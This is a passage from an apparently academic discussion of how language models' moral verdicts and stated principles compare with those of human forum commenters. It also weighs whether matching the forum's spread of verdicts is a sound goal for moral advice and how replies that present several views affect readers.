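Comparing verdicts leaves out the reasons people give for them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* covered 500 short cases, and the three leading models matched the majority of the human annotators in 88.3 to 88.9% of them. Pairs of people agreed 88.1% of the time, but matching a majority is easier than matching one person.

Agreement on principles was much lower. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap, or shared principles divided by all those picked.

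| Type of case | Two people | Person and model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral questions | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

Even two people overlap little in the principles they pick. If each picks two and they share one, they score 0.33, so an overlap of 0.350 between people and models is not strong evidence against the models. That overlap is 0.07 lower than the one between two people. It also includes four smaller open models, so the figure for the leading models alone could be higher or lower.

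The kinds of reasons given are better evidence of a difference between people and models, because a systematic shift in them is harder to dismiss as ordinary variation among people. When judging excuses, people most often classified them as irrelevant to the duty (38% of classifications), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" in 57%. People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and the models rarely cited it.

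A study of DMP should therefore compare the model's reasons with those of people who reached the same verdict, and use the overlap among those people's reasons as the standard. The model shouldn't be expected to reproduce one commenter's reasons exactly, because other commenters don't do so either.

### Is a forum's spread of verdicts a good target?

If the purpose is to simulate the forum, matching its verdicts is plainly the right aim. It is more doubtful for moral advice.

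Russo and colleagues argue that people are most likely to seek guidance on ambiguous cases, where models tend to approximate the majority's opinion and overlook other views. A model that gives everyone the same verdict makes a disputed question look settled. Because many people consult the same few models, it could also narrow the range of moral views in a society. Matching a population also means that a company doesn't have to decide who is right in every family quarrel.

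The main objection is that someone who asks for advice usually gets one answer. If 56% of people accept the brother's refusal, a model that matches them will tell 56% of users in the narrator's position that they are in the right and 44% that they are in the wrong. These users would get different verdicts on identical facts by chance. On the forum, by contrast, the narrator can read and weigh all the replies.

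The aim looks even worse in clear cases. If 5% of commenters excuse an obvious betrayal, a perfectly matched model will excuse it for one user in 20. A view's popularity may be some evidence for it, but doesn't justify it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* explicitly treats its majority verdicts as a point of comparison rather than moral truth. The forum's commenters also don't represent the wider public, and some of their verdicts will reflect careless reading or a bad mood.

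The arguments for matching are good reasons to tell users that people disagree. They are poor reasons to choose a user's verdict at random.

### Showing several views without changing the verdict

A model can tell users about disagreement even if it always gives the same verdict. If asked about the brother, it could answer that the refusal is acceptable because the narrator's first duty is to the children. It could add that many people would disagree, because the narrator can afford to help and the brother may not get another chance. This would not shrink the verdict gap, but the user would learn what the dispute is about. DMP-Overton also tries to fit several views into one reply.

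This approach largely avoids the worry about rationalisation, because the model attributes the opposing reasons to other people and doesn't give them as the basis for its own verdict.

Such replies can still influence people. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 participants judge dilemmas from the same forum, then showed some of them what share of forum users agreed with their verdict, without giving any arguments. Participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 5.3% of judgments in the control group and 15.9% in the group that saw the share. Where confidence could still rise, it did so in 8.6% of judgments in the control group and 25.9% in the other group.

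Someone who learns that most people disagree with them may reasonably become less sure. But these participants had not learned why others disagreed, so a reply that reports only percentages encourages people to follow the crowd. Information about how certain each side was had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues point out that confident allies may help people in a minority resist pressure, but may also keep them from correcting a mistaken judgment. Giving the reasons for each view at least lets users judge whether those reasons apply to their own case.

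A reply of this kind needs a different test from the verdict gap. Researchers could show it to people who hold the opposing view and ask whether it states their reasons as they would. They could then check whether its readers understand the disagreement better than readers of an ordinary reply, and whether the order of the views affects what readers decide.
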